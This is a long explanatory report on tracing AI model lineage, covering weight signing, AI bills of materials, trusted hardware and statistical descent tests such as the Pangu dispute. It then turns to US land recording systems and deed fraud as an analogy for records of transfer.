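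Even a secure key identifies only an account. The signer "birch-health.example" could be a shell company with no assets, so identifying it would be little help to a patient seeking compensation. A pseudonymous developer can also sign models. Using the same key for several models would show that one key holder released them, but not who that person is.

Signing is still worthwhile when the signer might lie, because the signer can't later change its statement undetected. If Dogwood's seller logs two parent models and a court's expert finds a third, the false statement is evidence against the seller. Birkholz and colleagues say this holds dishonest issuers accountable but doesn't prevent dishonesty. It works best on companies that have a reputation and money to lose, which is a serious limitation in a market with so many anonymous accounts.

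### Signing tools and adoption

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). OpenSSF is a software-security foundation whose members include Google and Microsoft. One OMS signature covers all of a model's files, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated OMS.

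Few model developers had signed anything before OMS. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%), though the share may be higher now. In ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded code changes. Programmers have had signing tools for many years and still leave most changes unsigned, so a voluntary system for models would probably also leave most of them unsigned for a long time. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that mandates increase the number of signatures and that good tools improve their quality.

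Signing a model takes little computing time. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits per weight, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a program hashing one gigabyte per second would finish in under two and a half minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticizes current systems for having to measure the whole model again after a small fine-tune. That could matter to a company that updates its models constantly, but would probably matter little to one that releases a few a year.

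### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software, now have fields for models, datasets and licences. If somebody finds a flaw in Alder, a company with accurate bills can search them for products that contain Alder or its descendants.

A bill of materials doesn't have to contain evidence for its entries. Sharif points out in an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that both formats record lineage without cryptographic verification. A signature on the bill would show who wrote it, but the parent model listed in it could still be wrong.

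In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published about 50 voluntary "minimum elements" for AI bills of materials. These include the model's hash and the signature of the bill's author. Ancestry mostly goes in a free-text description, together with the model's capabilities and limitations, although another field can show that one component largely derives from another. The guidance mentions models used for fine-tuning or distillation. Adding a dedicated field for each parent's hash would make it easier to trace models automatically.

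*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) objects that a list of optional elements can't serve as a minimum, and that some of the fields are too vague to be used consistently. Friedman and Leiserson propose a smaller common baseline. They report that several companies sell AI bills of materials and that more than one major contractor claims to use them internally, but they describe practice as "nascent". Missing metadata is another obstacle, since a tool can't copy a parent model's name from a model card that omits it.

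### Checking a quantised copy

The original developer's signature does not cover a quantised copy that somebody else made, because rounding the weights changes the hash. The person who quantised it can sign the copy, but could sign a sabotaged version just as easily.

Quantisation takes little compute, so a sceptic could repeat it and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded everything that the paper's checking procedure required. For 148 of them, only a record of the software version and build environment was missing, and the source weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) were available or traceable.

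The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced one. They supplied two missing details: how the compiler had handled certain multiplications and, for some models, the precision used for each part. With these, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor. The eighth came from an older software release whose build environment they could not find.

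These results suggest that the problem is mostly poor record-keeping. One compiler setting made the tested files match across machines, and it worsened a standard measure of text prediction by only 0.06%, which was within the margin of error. The calibration data is harder to reproduce, because recomputing it from the same text gave slightly different numbers. The maker therefore has to publish the original file, which is why Dogwood's record includes a calibration hash.

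Matching hashes would prove that Dogwood is a faithful quantisation of the merged model, but not that the merged model is safe. Fine-tuning is much harder to check this way. Repeating Birch's training would take another 2×10²² FLOP, and small differences in arithmetic or in the order of the data could still change the result.

### Independent and hardware-backed records

A platform that runs the training itself can record what happened without relying on the developer's account. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that takes a base model, data and settings, runs the training, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an attestation and a CycloneDX bill of materials. In their tests, it detected unauthorised changes to every kind of recorded file, with negligible slowdown.

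Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code might falsify the record, and the prototype supports only simple classification and regression tasks. Users must trust the platform's operator. A developer could also merge two models elsewhere and upload the result as a single base model, so the record would omit the merge.

Special hardware can reduce the need to trust the operator. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software that starts in this area and signs a report of the hash with a built-in key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines reports from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip and encrypts the connection between them. If the protected program hashes Alder, trains it to produce Birch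 and then hashes Birch, the signed report can link the two models.

The slowdown looks modest for running models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports under 7% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-weight one. Training involves much more traffic between chips, so these figures may not apply to it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) argues that training large models entirely inside the older, processor-only environments, which are still the most widely available, is often impractical. It proposes training on ordinary graphics chips while a protected processor recomputes a random sample of their work.

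Hardware-backed records are still mostly at the research stage. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected chips. A new open format, the Weight Custody Manifest, would restrict a model's weights to running on approved hardware. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the format's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

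### Keeping trade secrets

A full record could reveal a company's suppliers, datasets and training methods. Cursor presumably had commercial reasons not to mention Kimi at launch. The standard by Birkholz and colleagues lets a company keep a sensitive document private and log only its hash.

A plain hash would not hide a public parent, however. Anyone could hash Kimi K2.5 and look for a match in the log. The company should instead publish a commitment, which mixes in a secret random number:

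c = H(r ‖ h)

Here h is the parent's hash, r is the random number, ‖ joins the two, H is the hash function, and c is the value that goes in the log. Outsiders can't work out h from c. A court or customer who is later shown r and h can recompute c and confirm that the company hasn't substituted a different parent since the log entry. The company could still have committed to a false parent in the first place.

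Cursor could have logged such a commitment when it launched Composer 2 and revealed the parent model, Kimi, only to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. Other customers would still not have known which model Composer 2 was built on. A commitment also doesn't help the public find derivatives after someone discovers a flaw in the parent, unless a trusted party can open the commitments and warn the affected companies. The timing of entries can also hint at a model's parent, for example if a company logs a new model a few days after a supplier releases one.

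Zero-knowledge proofs could go further, since they let a developer prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a protocol for proving that a model came from a named public parent through a declared training process on a secret dataset. The protocol suits a company like Birch's developer, which might be willing to name Alder but not to publish its medical data. It is less useful to a company that wants to hide the parent.

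Proving every step of training takes a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural starting point, because the large base model stays fixed. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid most of that computation by proving only how well a finished model scores on text that an auditor chooses. The operations they covered took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But a stolen or relabelled model could pass the same test, so the proof does not establish a model's ancestry.

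## Testing descent from weights and outputs

A lineage test looks for statistical evidence of descent in a model's weights or outputs. Because the test doesn't depend on what anyone has declared, it might reveal that Dogwood's seller left Cedar out of its signed record.

### Why descent leaves traces

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights, which training then adjusts. A large model can store the same abilities in so many ways that two runs starting from different random weights end up with unrelated ones, even if the design and the data are identical. But fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to its parent's.

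A copied model's weights can be much more similar to the original's than to an unrelated model's. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, sampled weights from a 4-bit copy of the open model Mistral-7B and measured their cosine similarity to other models' weights. A score of 1 means two lists of numbers are proportional, and 0 means they show no similarity by this measure. The copy scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

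Outputs are weaker evidence of descent than weights, because models trained on much the same web text tend to give similar answers even if they are unrelated. A test on outputs therefore has to distinguish similarities due to descent from those due to overlapping training data.

### Independence tests on weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares two models' weights and has a known error rate. Its null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to reject, is that the models started from separate random weights. It produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true.

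To test whether one model descends from another, the tester needs to know how strong a match chance alone would produce. Training hundreds of new models to find out would be far too expensive, but the structure of neural networks makes this unnecessary. Each layer has thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements whose order is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. If the model started from random weights and was trained by an ordinary method, training was also exactly as likely to produce the reordered version as the real one. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

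The tester makes T randomly reordered copies of the first model and measures how similar the original and each copy are to the second model. If the two models are unrelated, the original is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of T + 1 scores. If the original ranks highest, the p-value is 1/(T + 1), so with 99 copies the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

A faster version of the test needs no copies. It pairs the hidden units of one model with those of the other so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall, then checks whether unit 1 is paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random and its statistics are known exactly, so the tester can compute a p-value for each layer and then combine them.

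The researchers tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the architecture of Llama's 7-billion-parameter version. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In the paper's examples, the faster version of the tests gave p-values of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, which were too small for the computer to store.

One of the related models was Llemma, which had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, an increase of 37.5%. If a single outsider had done all that extra training, the training would have exceeded the European Commission's one-third threshold. A model can therefore count as new in law even when its parent is easy to identify. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

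The guarantee covers only false matches, so the test can still miss related models. If one developer gave its model a random start and trained it in the usual way, the p-value is valid whatever the other developer did. Two models with separate random starts count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one is a distillation of the other. To check this, the researchers trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts. The p-values were scattered between 0.03 and 0.93, as expected for independent models.

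A second test by the same team can compare models with different architectures. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its results for 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. It can also compare single layers, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

### Traces of the training order

These tests need both models' weights, so they can't be used on a model that a company hosts without releasing its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by using the order of the ancestor's training data. Language models memorize recent training text slightly better than older text, much as a palimpsest, a reused parchment, shows its newest writing over traces of the old.

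Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order is random. Suppose a suspect model predicts texts from late in Alder's training slightly better than texts from early on. An unrelated model would have no reason to show this pattern, even if it had learned from the same texts in another order. The test statistic is a rank correlation:

ρ = corr(log μ(xᵢ) − log μ₀(xᵢ), tᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text from Alder's training, tᵢ is its place in the training order, and μ(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect model assigns to it. The second term, μ₀(xᵢ), is the probability from a reference model known to be unrelated to Alder's run. Subtracting it accounts for some texts being easier to predict than others, and reduces the number of queries about tenfold.

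The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it can be detected with enough text. The researchers tested more than 40 derivatives of the open Pythia and OLMo models, using 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six derivatives. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting text than their parents.

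The test also found an error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study how training works. According to its name and documentation, the model was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but the test found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it was trained on the ordinary version.

Here too, the guarantee covers false matches and applies to one particular training run. It assumes that the accuser reports the training order honestly. A dishonest accuser could sort its documents by how well the suspect model predicts them and claim that this was its training order, which would produce a perfect correlation. Recording the order in a public log before the suspect model's release would rule this out.

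Many developers don't want to disclose their training data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only the order of one harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles. They also tried to identify a model from its published text alone. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens, while the other needed only a few hundred but required the tester to retrain several copies of the ancestor on reshuffled data.

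### Finding several ancestors at once

An investigator may have dozens of candidates and not know how many are real ancestors. The Model Provenance Set, which Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, picks out a group of likely ancestors using only outputs. It works in a loop:

1. Give the target model g and every candidate fᵢ the same prompts, and calculate a distance for each prompt xₜ, Lᵢₜ = 1 − s(fᵢ(xₜ), g(xₜ)). The similarity s runs from 0 to 1. One version of the method compares the next token that each model predicts, and another compares the meaning of the responses.
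2. Give each candidate a score, tᵢ = (L̄ᵢ − L̄)/SEᵢ. L̄ᵢ is its average distance from the target, L̄ is the average over all candidates, and SEᵢ is the standard error of the difference. A very negative score means that the candidate is unusually close.
3. For each prompt, shuffle the distances among the candidates, then recalculate the lowest score. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose lowest score is at least as low as the real one.
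4. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, move the closest candidate into the set of ancestors and start again with the others. Otherwise stop.

The benchmark contained 455 models from Hugging Face with up to 3 billion weights each. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set of ancestors the test identified included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. Each test used 100,000 prompts, though these were only short unfinished sentences.

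Under the paper's theorem, the set has at least a 95% probability of including every true ancestor among the candidates, given enough prompts. This limits missed ancestors but not false ones, so a set of all 50 candidates would satisfy the theorem. The stopping rule limits false ancestors, but its 5% error rate assumes that all unrelated candidates are equally distant from the target.

That assumption is doubtful for models trained on similar data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that such models can behave more like each other than a real derivative does like its parent. Comparisons of internal activity have the same problem. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with no derivation links and found similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was closer to Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.685, than to its own instruction-tuned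 version, at 0.674. In Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, larger pools gave worse results for direct parents because they were more likely to include similar models from the same family.

The method also needs unrelated candidates for comparison. If Birch and Cedar were the only candidates and were equally close to Dogwood, neither would stand out and the set would be empty.

Qiu and colleagues propose using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score", with a high value as evidence that a model does not derive from any candidate. The score averaged more than 0.85 when no ancestor was among the candidates and almost zero when one was. But a high p-value means only that the test found no evidence of descent from the models tested. The 0.85 average also suggests that the null hypothesis is a rough approximation, since exact p-values for unrelated models would average 0.5.

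### Splitting a merge into its parents

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. It samples weights at the same positions in every model, reading 100 to 300 megabytes for a 7-billion-weight model instead of the full 15 gigabytes. Most merging methods combine the parents' weights in some proportion, so the sampled weights combine in the same proportion.

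Let a, b and c be the samples from Alder, Birch and Cedar, and y the sample from the model that Dogwood's seller made by merging Birch and Cedar. The tool finds the shares β that best fit

y − a ≈ β₁(b − a) + β₂(c − a)

and assigns Alder whatever is left, 1 − β₁ − β₂. Subtracting a is essential. Birch and Cedar are both almost identical to Alder, so a fit to their raw weights could hardly tell them apart, but their differences from Alder are nearly unrelated to each other. With Birch's share at 0.6 and Cedar's at 0.4, the fit should recover those numbers and give Alder zero.

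If the investigator did not know Cedar existed, the fit would give roughly 60% Birch and 40% Alder, as if someone had blended Birch back into its own parent. It would also leave a large remainder, which could come from an undeclared parent or from fine-tuning after the merge and would be a good reason to question the seller.

The researchers tested the method on merges whose makers had published the recipe. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were very similar. The tool confirms a merge only if combining the parents removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, because adding an irrelevant second parent can remove about 25% by chance.

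These shares have no formal guarantee and depend on the list of candidates. When the list for another model, AlphaMonarch-7B, contained its grandparents but not its actual parent, the fit assigned 44% to one grandparent. Dogwood is also quantised, and rounding to 4 bits changes the weights about as much as a light fine-tune does, so the tool could probably still recognise Alder but might not separate Birch from Cedar. The seller's file from before quantisation would be much better evidence.

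### False matches in a large search

A test that rarely makes mistakes can still produce many false ancestors if an investigator uses it on enough candidates. Suppose someone compares Dogwood with 10,000 unrelated models:

| False-match rate per pair | Expected false ancestors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 10% |
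| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.01 | 1% |

To keep the chance of any false match under 1%, the investigator needs a false-match rate of roughly one in a million per pair. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but false matches may cluster, because a model that resembles one member of a family is likely to resemble the others.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) describe a recent output test that asks multiple-choice questions and checks whether the suspect repeats the source model's unusual wrong answers. It caught 87.8% of related pairs at a false-match rate of 1%, much better than the four older methods they compared it with. But if one of 10,001 candidates were Dogwood's real parent, the test would flag about 100 unrelated models along with it. The test is far more useful when other evidence, such as a leftover configuration file, has already narrowed the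 list to two or three candidates.

Small benchmarks can't establish very low error rates. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons, but that result is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. Showing a rate of one in a million this way would take about three million unrelated pairs with no errors. Zhu and colleagues' exact tests avoid this problem because their error rate follows from a mathematical argument. For models of the same design, an investigator could screen thousands of candidates with a method that takes little compute, then run an exact test on the few that remain.

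### False claims of descent

An accuser may also want a match and choose test inputs that produce one. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, showed how easily the choice of inputs can influence REEF, a method that compares two models' internal activity. Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B had a similarity score of 0.20 on one set of questions and 0.68 on a set of film-review sentences. REEF's developers treat scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, so the choice of dataset could change the verdict.

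Deliberately searching for inputs works even better. Against another method, HuRef, the researchers found inputs that made Llama 2 7B look like the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B, raising the similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model. A test that uses only weights has no inputs to choose, but the accuser can still try ten such tests and report the one with the highest score, so it matters who picks the test and when.

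### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had made it by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. Upcycling means copying parts of an existing model to form the subnetworks and then continuing the training.

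*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which control how the model relates one word to another. Plotted layer by layer, these measurements form a curve for each model. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, whereas most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. A model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own also had a curve much like its parent's.

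Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder reported Huawei's statement that it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, and noted that the accusers' analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived.

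The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, 2025). The notice shows that Huawei reused some code, but not that it reused weights. Huawei replied that the model had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

The correlation is a good reason for suspicion but is far from proof. Each curve has only one point per layer, and smooth curves can resemble each other by chance. The accusers' main comparison covered twelve models, or 66 pairs. Even if all the other pairs had been unrelated, the highest score out of 66 would be weak evidence that the false-match rate is as low as one in a thousand. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later found that the method's scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized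 models in the same series. A high score can therefore come from similar design and training.

Both models' weights were public, so a test that can compare different architectures, such as Zhu and colleagues' second one, would have been more convincing. Alibaba's usual licence for Qwen models allows derivatives, so the more serious accusation was probably that Huawei had misdescribed how it made its model.

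### Distillation and the direction of descent

Weight tests can't detect distillation into a new model, and their results can even be misleading. DeepSeek made some smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own R1 model. Zhang, Xu and Zheng's weight test correctly matched these smaller models to the Qwen and Llama models they started from, but it could not have revealed that they were trained on R1's outputs.

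Output tests might detect a resemblance between student and teacher, but shared training data could also cause it. A test for traces of the order of the teacher's training data would be more specific if those traces survived distillation. That is uncertain, because Kuditipudi and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuned and averaged models. Anthropic, for example, could check privately whether Kimi K3 reflects the order of Fable's training data. A match would be strong evidence of some link, but outsiders would need to see at least part of that order to confirm it.

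A match also doesn't show which model came first. Independence is symmetrical, so Zhu and colleagues' tests give related results for parent and child, child and parent, or two siblings. Birch and Cedar would match each other although neither derives from the other. An investigator needs something more to establish direction:

- The training-order test can provide it, because a model can reflect the order of Alder's training only if some of its behaviour comes from that run.
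- In a merge, the shares give a hint. The merged model is 0.6 Birch plus 0.4 Cedar, while writing Birch in terms of the other two takes about 1.67 of the merged model minus 0.67 of Cedar. Negative shares are unusual, though some developers do subtract models on purpose.
- Dates help too. A signed log entry for Alder that is older than any trace of Birch makes it hard to argue that Alder came from Birch.

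Researchers have also reconstructed family trees that show which model descends from which, using the distances between models' weights and assumptions about how families grow. Bin Adil and Aamir note that undocumented merges and distillation remain open problems for this approach.

### What a court would need

When deciding which scientific evidence to trust, judges in American federal courts consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and whether it has a known error rate. Zhu and colleagues' exact tests do well on both criteria, at least for models of the same design, while a bare similarity score like the one in the Pangu dispute does poorly.

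A court would first need the exact files, identified by their hashes, and an expert with access to both models' weights. Zhang, Xu and Zheng assume a trusted verifier who gets this access only for the investigation. In an EU product liability case, a disclosure order could cover the defendant's weights. The expert should choose the test, the inputs and the threshold before seeing any results, and the other side should be able to repeat the work.

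The error rate should come from difficult comparisons, such as unrelated models with the same design or similar training data. The expert should also say how many candidates the search covered before it identified Birch. With a 0.1% false-match rate, a match is much stronger evidence if Birch was the only suspect than if it was the best match among 10,000 candidates, where about ten unrelated models would be expected to match by chance.

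A negative result deserves less weight than a positive one. Someone determined to hide a model's origins can weaken some tests, and Stemma's evaluation assumes that nobody is trying to evade detection. If several different tests all find no sign of descent, descent becomes less likely, but a court shouldn't treat one negative result as proof that a model is original.

Even a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸ supports only the conclusion that two files do not come from separate random starts. It doesn't account for the possibility that somebody tested the wrong file, which is far more likely than such a coincidence. It also doesn't establish whether a dangerous flaw came from the shared ancestor. For the patient injured by Dogwood's advice, a match with Alder would show only that Alder's developer is a possible defendant.

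## Recording systems: public files of transfers without a guarantee

A lineage test can't show who has the right to sell a model. Land buyers have a similar problem, because inspecting a field doesn't show whether the seller still owns it. Most US counties deal with this through a recording system, a public file of transfer documents. The file gives notice of people's claims and helps courts rank them, but the county does not guarantee that any claim is valid.

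### The no-better-right rule

Under an old common-law rule, nobody can pass on a better right than they have. Open Casebook's *Recording Acts* illustrates this rule with George C. Parker, a New York con artist who specialised in selling the Brooklyn Bridge around 1900. His buyers got nothing, however convincing their documents looked, because he didn't own the bridge.

The rule can also hurt people who buy from someone who really did own the property. Suppose Ruth sells a field to Ann on Monday and sells it again to Ben on Tuesday. Ben doesn't get the field, because Ruth no longer owns it. Arruñada, in *Property Enforcement as Organized Consent*, describes a defrauded buyer like Ben as having only a contractual right against the seller. That right is worth little if Ruth has disappeared or spent the money.

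Recording softens the rule. Once Ann files her deed, the law treats later buyers as knowing about it even if they never looked, which lawyers call constructive notice. If she doesn't file it, she may lose the field to Ben. This gives Ann a strong reason to file and Ben a strong reason to search. But recording protects Ben only against claims that Ann could have filed, so it would not have helped Parker's customers.

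### A sale in a US county

Suppose Ellen agrees to sell her house to Frank. Before the sale, a title searcher looks for Ellen's name in the county's index of grantees (people who received land) to find out who sold her the house. The searcher then looks up that seller the same way, and so on back through the decades. This sequence of transfers is the chain of title.

Next, the searcher looks up each past owner in the index of grantors (people who gave land or rights in it). This may reveal a mortgage, a second sale or an easement, such as a neighbour's right to use the driveway. The search for each owner stops at the date that owner sold. If the search finds a problem, such as an old mortgage that Ellen repaid but the lender never released, somebody usually fixes it before the sale.

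Ellen then signs the deed, and Frank's side files it with the county recorder. The recorder's staff copy and index it but do not judge whether it is legally effective. *Torrens and Recording* (McCormack, 1992) describes the government as a mere depository. A recorded deed may be presumed valid, but other people can rebut that presumption. An unrecorded deed can also be valid between Ellen and Frank, so Frank records mainly to protect himself against third parties.

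Finally, a title insurer covers some of the remaining risk for a one-off premium. It promises to pay for covered defects that existed at the time of the sale and to defend the policyholder in court. The bank's policy protects only the bank, so Frank needs a separate owner's policy.

### Selling the same land twice

States use three rules to choose between rival buyers:

- Under a race rule, the first buyer to record wins, even if that buyer knew about the other sale.
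- Under a notice rule, the later buyer wins if they paid for the land without notice of the earlier sale. It doesn't matter who records first after that.
- Under a race-notice rule, the later buyer has to have paid without notice and also recorded first.

Ruth's two sales show the difference. In every row of the table, Ann had not yet recorded her deed when Ben paid.

| What Ben knew, and who recorded first | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
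|---|---|---|---|
| Ben didn't know about Ann; Ann recorded first | Ann | Ben | Ann |
| Ben knew about Ann; Ben recorded first | Ben | Ann | Ann |
| Ben didn't know about Ann; Ben recorded first | Ben | Ben | Ben |

*Argent v. Wachovia*, a Florida case from 2010, had the same pattern as the first row. A couple mortgaged a property to one lender for $90,000 in August 2004 and to another for $65,000 that December. The first lender didn't record its mortgage until 5 January 2005, and the second recorded on 31 January. The trial court thought Florida had a race-notice rule and ranked the August mortgage first. The appeals court reversed because Florida has a notice rule, and the second lender had no notice of the August mortgage when it lent the money.

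Early American statutes used something close to a pure race rule, according to an essay by the legal scholar Carol Rose that Open Casebook reprints. Judges and legislators disliked rewarding a buyer who knew the land already belonged to someone else, and only a handful of states still apply the race rule strictly. The newer rules are fairer but make the public file less reliable, because a buyer may also have notice of claims that aren't in it. In one case Rose describes, a buyer lost to an earlier unrecorded claim because he should have asked who had been shovelling manure onto the land.

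### Forged deeds

Recording a forged deed does not make it valid. In 2008 the New York *Daily News* recorded a fake deed to the Empire State Building, with a bogus notary stamp and Fay Wray, the star of *King Kong*, listed as a witness. Clerks accepted it without checking any of the details, but the newspaper did not gain ownership of the building.

The no-better-right rule protects the real owner rather than innocent buyers. Suppose a forger sells Ellen's house to Gary, who sells it to Hana, and Gary and Hana both record their deeds. Hana's searcher would find an apparently unbroken chain, yet Ellen could still reclaim the house. Hana would have to recover her money from Gary or an insurer. Moss and Beck (2022), in *What is the issue with land registration?*, argue that deed systems therefore give true owners the most protection. Where the state guarantees title, an owner like Ellen may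 have to accept money instead of the house.

In a common modern form of deed fraud, someone uses fake identity documents to impersonate the owner of vacant land or an empty house, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Deed fraud other realty scams on the upswing*. Illinois passed a law in 2025 to help victims locally, and the Maine Legislature's *Commission to Recommend Methods for Preventing Deed Fraud in the State* lists background material for an official inquiry in Maine.

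Nobody seems to know how common deed fraud is. The Illinois Attorney General's *Beware of the Home Title Theft* says that official statistics do not track it separately. It gives the FBI's 2024 totals for all real estate and rental fraud, which were 9,359 complaints and $173.6 million in losses. For 2025, Inman's *FBI report online real estate fraud is on the rise* (2026) gives 12,368 complaints and more than $275 million in losses, still well below the $397 million lost in 2022. These figures include bad property investments and fake rentals, so they are a poor measure of deed forgery. They also leave out victims who never complained to the FBI.

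### Documents that a search will miss

A genuine document can be on file and still not bind a later buyer. In *Hartig v. Stratman* (2000), an Indiana homeowner had agreed to share a driveway with the neighbours and then sold the house. The county recorded the sale at 2:24 p.m. and the driveway agreement at 2:25 p.m. Someone searching the records for a later buyer would have stopped looking under the old owner's name at the 2:24 entry, so the agreement was outside the chain of title and did not bind the buyer.

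One unrecorded transfer can hide every later one. In *Board of Education v. Hughes* (1912), two dealers bought a lot in Minneapolis and sold it to the school board, which recorded its deed within about ten weeks. The dealers didn't record their own purchase for almost another year. By then a man named Hughes had recorded a rival deed from the original owner. The court treated Hughes as the later buyer because he had filled in the buyer's name on his deed only shortly before recording it. He won because, although the board's deed was on file, the records showed no connection between the original owner and the dealers who had signed it.

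Spelling mistakes have a similar effect. An Ohio company won a court judgment against Michael Bolan, which should have given it a claim on his house, but the index listed him as "Bolen". In 1988 an appeals court held that people who later bought the house took it free of the claim, because checking every similar-sounding name would make searches too expensive. In Florida, the later buyer bears the risk of an indexing mistake, because a document counts as recorded once the clerk has given it an official number, even if nobody can find it in the index.

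Some interests never enter the file. McCormack lists short leases, certain rights of spouses, builders' liens not yet filed, and rights that people gain by occupying or using land for many years. A visit to the property will reveal only some of these.

Another weakness is that searchers repeat each other's work. If a house sells five times in forty years, five searchers may each have to interpret the same deed from 1950. Indexes that group documents by parcel and title companies' private databases speed this up, but somebody still has to decide what the documents mean. McCormack thinks critics exaggerate the waste, because an official who judged every document on arrival would spend time on many problems that later events make irrelevant, whereas a searcher can look at the whole history at once and ignore them.

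### MERS and the foreclosure crisis

Mortgages are a harder test of a recording system than houses, because lenders resell them so often. A home loan consists of a note, in which the borrower promises to repay, and a mortgage, which lets the lender take the house if the borrower doesn't. When lenders began bundling loans into securities, one loan could pass through several companies within weeks. Recording each transfer meant preparing a document and paying the county a fee.

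In the mid-1990s, large lenders and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy home loans, set up Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems, or MERS. County records named MERS as the mortgage holder on behalf of the lender. When a loan was resold to another MERS member, the members updated a private database but not the county record. Anyone searching the public file could see that a mortgage existed, but not who owned the debt.

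By around 2010, MERS was involved in about 60% of US home mortgages, according to common estimates. New York's attorney general sued MERS and several banks in 2012, alleging that more than 70 million loans had involved MERS and that over $2 billion in recording fees had been avoided, or roughly $29 per loan. He also alleged that MERS had let more than 20,000 employees of its member companies sign documents as its officers, so a bank's own employee could sign a mortgage over from MERS to the bank.

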